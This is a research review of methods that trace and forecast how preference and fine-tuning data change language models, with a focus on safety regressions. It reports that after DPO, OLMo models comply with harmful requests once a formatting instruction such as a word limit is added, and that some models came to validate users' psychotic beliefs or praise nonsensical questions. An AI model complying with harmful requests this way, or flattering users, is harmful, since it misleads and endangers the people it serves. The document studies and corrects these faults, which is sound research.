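In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri studied a fault that arose unintentionally during training. After SFT, OLMo 2 7B refused requests such as writing a message that spreads false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied much more often if the user added a formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". The effect was stronger in the 32B model.

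The researchers described the behaviour and the training data with the same kind of vector. Both vectors use activations from the SFT checkpoint, averaged over the tokens of a response:

behaviour vector = a(x, y_DPO) − a(x, y_SFT)

pair vector = a(x, y_accepted) − a(x, y_rejected)

In the first line, x is a test prompt, and the two responses come from the checkpoints after and before DPO. In the second, x is a training prompt, and the responses are its accepted and rejected ones, so this line adapts the projection difference to preference pairs. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behaviour vector over 150 harmful requests that the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO checkpoint answered. They ranked all 378,000 training pairs by cosine similarity with this average, which they call a probe. In the top pairs, such as one whose prompt asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, the accepted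 response complied and the rejected one refused.

They then edited the data, repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint, and tested each model on 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | No loss in mathematics or instruction-following, and no extra refusals of safe requests |
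| Swap the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% | Small loss in mathematics |
| Remove data from four of the 20 source models | 84% | No loss in mathematics |

If every pair had a fixed effect, swapping labels would do twice as much as removing the pairs, because it would remove each pair's effect and add an equal one in the opposite direction. The actual gain from swapping was much smaller, partly because a rate can't fall below zero. The third edit drops four of the 20 language models that wrote the dataset's responses. This could remove far more than 30,000 pairs, so the 84 per cent is not directly comparable with the other two figures.

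Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs. One adapted LESS, a gradient-based influence method, to DPO. The other used GPT-5-mini to rate how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. The probe did best when they removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better at the smallest number of removals they tried. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with GPT-5-mini.

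The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find suitable prompts, the researchers generated 8,000 candidates and had both checkpoints answer each one 100 times with a formatting instruction and 100 times without. GPT-5-mini then scored all 3.2 million responses. A smaller search might have been enough, but a team that needs a probe for only one behaviour is unlikely to see a tenfold saving.

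The study explains and then steers a change only after training has produced it, because the behaviour vector requires responses from the finished DPO model. Everything else the method needs was available before DPO, so a team that already suspected this fault could have written the compliant answers itself and ranked the pairs before training.

### Every behaviour has a most influential example

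Even with a ranking made in advance, the team could not have predicted that the model would become more compliant, because any behaviour has a most influential example, including a behaviour that the dataset as a whole discourages. *where do llm values come from* makes this argument about a different fault in OLMo 3 7B, which began to validate users' psychotic beliefs after DPO. Using the same kind of score, the researchers found that the top pair favoured compliance, which seems to explain the change. But the bottom pair favoured refusal, and the scores do not show why pairs like that one failed to prevent the change.

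The problem shows up in Xiao and Aranguri's scores, where the top pair had a cosine similarity of 0.59 with the probe and the bottom pair had −0.63. By this measure, the strongest single pair in the dataset taught the model to refuse. When they clustered random test prompts with random training pairs, they found two groups of harmful prompts that the model had begun to answer, one matched to pairs whose accepted responses complied and the other to pairs whose accepted responses refused.

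A ranking does not give a dataset's net effect, as in the earlier example of 10,000 question-and-answer pairs. To get a direction, a team has to combine the scores, which the other two studies do by averaging over the data.

### How predictive data debugging works

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe a method that Goodfire calls predictive data debugging. They applied it to Dolci, the preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs that Ai2 built for OLMo 3. Their main forecast was for Llama-3.1-8B, however, which they first put through SFT on OLMo's data. The forecast then has six steps:

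1. Train a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on one layer of the SFT model.
2. Group features that tend to be active on the same texts. This gave 814 groups, which stand for broader concepts, such as Jewish and Christian scripture and worship.
3. Run the SFT model over both responses in every pair, and record the share of tokens on which each feature is active.
4. Score every pair on every group. A feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1 per cent of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over the group's features.
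5. Sort the pairs into 512 topics, according to the concepts that appear in either response.
6. For each topic and each group of features, subtract the average score outside the topic from the average score inside it. Discard any difference whose sign is not the same in both halves of the data.

Suppose a group has four features. The first is active on 5% of the tokens in the chosen response and 4% in the rejected one, so it passes the threshold in both and counts as 0. The third (0.5% and 0%) passes in neither and also counts as 0. The second (3% and 0%) and fourth (2% and 0.2%) pass only in the chosen response, so each counts as +1, and the pair scores 2/4 = 0.5. If pairs on this topic average 0.5 and all other pairs average 0.1, the difference is 0.4, and the hypothesis is that DPO will strengthen the concept on this topic.

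Step 5 sorts pairs without regard to which response contains a concept. If the researchers had sorted pairs by the difference between their responses, the sorting itself would have made each topic's concept more common in either the chosen or the rejected responses. The subtraction in step 6 corrects for features that are more common in chosen responses across the whole dataset, for example because those responses are longer.

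A second version of the method first groups the features that are active in prompts. For each group, it picks out the pairs that express the group most strongly and tests which features distinguish their chosen responses from their rejected ones. This can tell a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice. In both versions, GPT-5-mini writes a description of each group so that a person can browse the results.

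### What the R² of 0.9 compares

To test the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues sampled responses to Dolci prompts from the Llama model before and after DPO, and measured how much more or less each group of features appeared. The first version's predictions matched these changes with an R² of 0.9, and the prompt-based version's with an R² of 0.58. They expected the second figure to be lower because many prompt groups make up only about 0.1 per cent of the data.

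The 0.9 comes from one DPO run on one model, which is not an OLMo model, with features from one layer and prompts from the preference dataset itself. Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, describes the result more broadly, as a match with "what the model actually learns", and introduces the method as a way to predict the effects of reinforcement learning. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result, because it is building the method into Silico, a platform it sells to people who train models.

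The R² doesn't show how much the sparse autoencoder contributes, because there is no other forecast to compare it with. DPO makes chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones, so the trained model's answers to the same kinds of prompt will probably come to resemble the chosen responses. If those contain more tables and bold text, counting them would predict part of the change. A text embedding might predict more.

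A few large changes can also produce a high R². Suppose the predictions and outcomes for 98 groups of features are unrelated, and both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the method correctly predicts that two more groups will rise by 3, the R² over all 100 groups is 0.90. A rank correlation, or an R² calculated without the largest changes, would show whether the method also works for the less obvious concepts.

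Bhalla and colleagues also checked some specific predictions. The method had found many pairs in Dolci whose chosen response complies with an unsafe request, often one framed as fiction, and DPO did make the model less safe. The prompt-based version predicted four odder effects, and all four behaviours increased. But the researchers present these as some of their most striking findings, and they do not report how many of, for example, the top 50 hypotheses came true. A team would need that figure to decide how many warnings to investigate.

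### Using the forecasts to change training

Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways to stop DPO from teaching an unwanted concept. They removed pairs or tokens that express it, added an instruction that asks for it during training only, steered the model's activations during training, or changed the DPO loss. The last of these, reward shaping, gave the most consistent safety results. Let Δ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and let s⁺ and s⁻ measure how strongly the chosen and rejected responses express refusal. The new loss is

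−log σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻)),

where β is the usual DPO constant and λ is negative.

At the start of training, Δ is zero, and in ordinary DPO every pair pushes on the model with a relative strength of 0.5. With λ = −2, a pair whose chosen response complies and whose rejected response refuses might have s⁺ − s⁻ = −1. The added term is then +2, which lowers the strength to 0.12. For a pair with the opposite labels, the strength rises to 0.88. Reward shaping can therefore suppress a lesson or amplify it, and it amplifies more directly than removing pairs can.

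The table shows the average percentage of harmful responses on safety benchmarks. For the two smaller models, the results for the edited runs come from the best of several settings.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | 5% of pairs removed | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
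| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 0.3 |

Both edits kept nearly all of DPO's gains on general benchmarks. But after reward shaping, three of the four models answered fewer harmless requests than before DPO. In OLMo 3 7B, the share fell from 89.6 to 80.4 per cent. When the researchers removed pairs instead, all four models answered more harmless requests than before DPO.

These results provide little evidence about the accuracy of the forecast. The researchers chose the pairs and calculated s⁺ and s⁻ using a refusal direction, computed from the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, not the groups of features from the forecasting method. A team that already worried about refusals could have made the same edits without a forecast.

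The four odd behaviours are a better test, because the forecast identified both the behaviour and the examples that seemed to teach it. One was a genre of comic fan fiction in which a character's flatulence kills fish. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts for each behaviour. (Ai2's article describes the fan-fiction effect as a change in OLMo.)

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | Matching examples removed | Best reward shaping |
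|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |
| Writes the fan fiction (average score for typical elements) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 to 3.91 | Not reported |
| Invents web links on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Praises nonsensical physics questions (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | Not reported | 1.80 |

Every forecast had the right direction, but removing the examples behind the forecasts did little to reduce the predicted behaviours. Only the fall in invented links was statistically significant. For the fan fiction, the researchers later found a much larger set of similar examples in the SFT data, and suspect that other preference pairs strengthened what the model had already learned there. A forecast can therefore be right about a behaviour even if the examples it points to are not the main cause.

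Work on SFT suggests that this is common. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a pre-SFT version of OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and looked for the sources of seven behaviours. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, a probe, activation differences and a language-model judge, then retrained without the top 10 or 25 per cent. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 10 per cent of the data did not change how often the model told users that their feelings were valid.

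The probe and the judge did work as ranking methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. After training on the full mixture, 18.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing the half of the data that the probe ranked highest lowered this to 2.7 per cent, and using the judge's ranking lowered it to zero. Using EK-FAC's ranking lowered it only to 12.2 per cent, little better than the 13.9 per cent from random removal.

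In the ordinary SFT data, refusal was the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could clearly reduce by removing examples. Both Goodfire studies also got their best results on refusal, so those results may not carry over to other behaviours. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the other behaviours. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned an assistant persona with these habits, and that almost any SFT data would bring it out. If so, a forecast based on the concepts in the dataset would miss the change, because coding problems contain very little about users' feelings.

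### Ranking changes in 265 values

The values study tried to forecast how a model's priorities would change. Its test had 43,960 queries, each setting two values against each other from a list of 265 that included playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. A language model judged how far each answer favoured either value, and the researchers combined the results into one score per value, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. In OLMo 3 7B, values related to safety rose during SFT and fell during DPO. The final reinforcement learning stage changed little.

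To predict such changes, the researchers represented each training example i as a vector dᵢ and each value as a direction v, which they derived from example answers in the test. The forecast for a value was the average projection over the n examples:

forecast = (1/n) Σ dᵢ · v.

They compared three versions of dᵢ. The first was the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The second was a difference in activations, which for DPO is the pair vector Xiao and Aranguri used. The third replaced the activations with text embeddings from a separate model, so it used no information about the model being trained.

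A value can have a positive forecast and still not rise, because its direction may include something that nearly all training data share, such as fluent writing. If that shared part alone contributes 5 to the projection, a forecast of 4.8 means the rest of the direction contributes −0.2. The researchers therefore compared only the order of the 265 forecasts with the order of the actual changes.

The rank correlations were generally positive across several OLMo, Llama and Gemma models. Activations worked best for DPO, while text embeddings did surprisingly well for SFT, often beating methods that use the model's internals. Embeddings failed on a dataset of buggy code that lowered some safety-related values, since the embeddings of this code resemble those of ordinary code. Activations gave a moderate correlation on the same dataset. Using only 1 per cent of each dataset gave similar forecasts,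 so the relevant signal seems to be spread throughout the data.

The forecasts failed on both of OLMo 3's SFT stages and on a preference dataset about harmlessness. In SFT, the activation method compares the training answers with the ones the model would naturally give, which may mean little for a model that has yet to become an assistant. For the harmlessness data, the forecast was a safer model, but the model became less safe. The chosen responses in that data are safer than the rejected ones but much less safe than the model's own. Suppose the chosen response scores 4 for safety, the rejected one 2 and the model's own 8. The difference within the pair is +2, which predicts a safer model, but training on the pair favours a response that is 4 points less safe than what the model would have written.

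An experiment with swapped labels exposed another weakness. The researchers ran DPO on 16,000 pairs, then again with the chosen and rejected responses swapped in every pair. The swap reverses the sign of every pair vector, so the method forecasts equal and opposite changes. But the swapped data, which favoured refusal, produced larger and more predictable changes in the values. It was evidently easier to make this model safer than to undo its safety training. The average projection can't capture this difference because it doesn't measure how readily the model moves in each direction.

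Much of the success may come from a single factor, refusal. Many of the values, such as respect for intellectual property, are ones that a model expresses by refusing, so they rise and fall together. Knowing only whether refusals would increase would therefore be enough to predict much of the ranking. The forecasts sometimes did better than this, and they could also indicate which way refusals would move, which a list of refusal-related values can't. The researchers wrote a new version of the test without refusals, but the changes in values still correlated with refusal, though less strongly. They call the results "somewhat inconclusive" and suspect that their approximations are too simple.

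### Why one forecast looks so much stronger

The forecasting tasks in the two studies differed greatly in difficulty, so an R² of 0.9 in one and "somewhat inconclusive" results in the other don't amount to a disagreement about whether such forecasts work.

| | Bhalla and colleagues | *where do llm values come from* |
|---|---|---|
| What they forecast | Change in groups of features in the model's responses | Order of changes in 265 values |
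| Test prompts | From the preference dataset | Written separately, to set values against each other |
| Training runs | One DPO run for the R² | Several SFT and DPO runs on different models |
| Measure of success | R² | Rank correlation |
| Rival predictions | None | Text embeddings and a refusal score |

The test prompts probably matter most. Bhalla and colleagues measured the same features in the training responses and in the model's later responses to similar prompts, so they mainly had to predict how well the model would imitate its data. The values study had to predict answers to new kinds of question, as judged by another model. Its researchers also looked for cases where their method would fail, and found several. Bhalla and colleagues' method might have the same problems on the harmlessness data or on pairs with swapped labels, because it also compares chosen with rejected responses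 and ignores what the model would have written.

### Features of the text and mechanisms in the model

Neither study forecasts which mechanisms, meaning components or circuits, will become stronger. The values study uses activations to represent the data, but it tests the forecast on the model's answers. Bhalla and colleagues come closer because their forecast is about internal features, but they compare the two models on responses each model wrote itself. If the DPO model writes more tables, features for tables will be more active on its responses even if those features respond to a given table exactly as before. To separate a change in the features from a change in what the model writes, the researchers could run both models on the same texts and compare the activations, then amplify the features in each model to see whether their effect on the output had changed.

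They did run a test of the second kind for refusal. They added the SFT model's refusal direction to each trained model's activations, or subtracted it, and recorded how often the model refused. After ordinary DPO, the direction still had largely the same effect, although the model complied with more harmful requests. DPO may therefore have changed how readily prompts activate the refusal direction more than it changed what the direction does once active.

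One of the edited training methods had the opposite result. When the researchers steered activations away from refusal on some of the chosen responses during training, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses only 5.9 per cent of the time, compared with 21.7 per cent after ordinary DPO. But subtracting the refusal direction from this model's activations was now less effective at making it comply, even when they recomputed the direction from the trained model. Someone who correctly forecast more refusals in this run would have been wrong to infer that the refusal direction would gain influence over the output.
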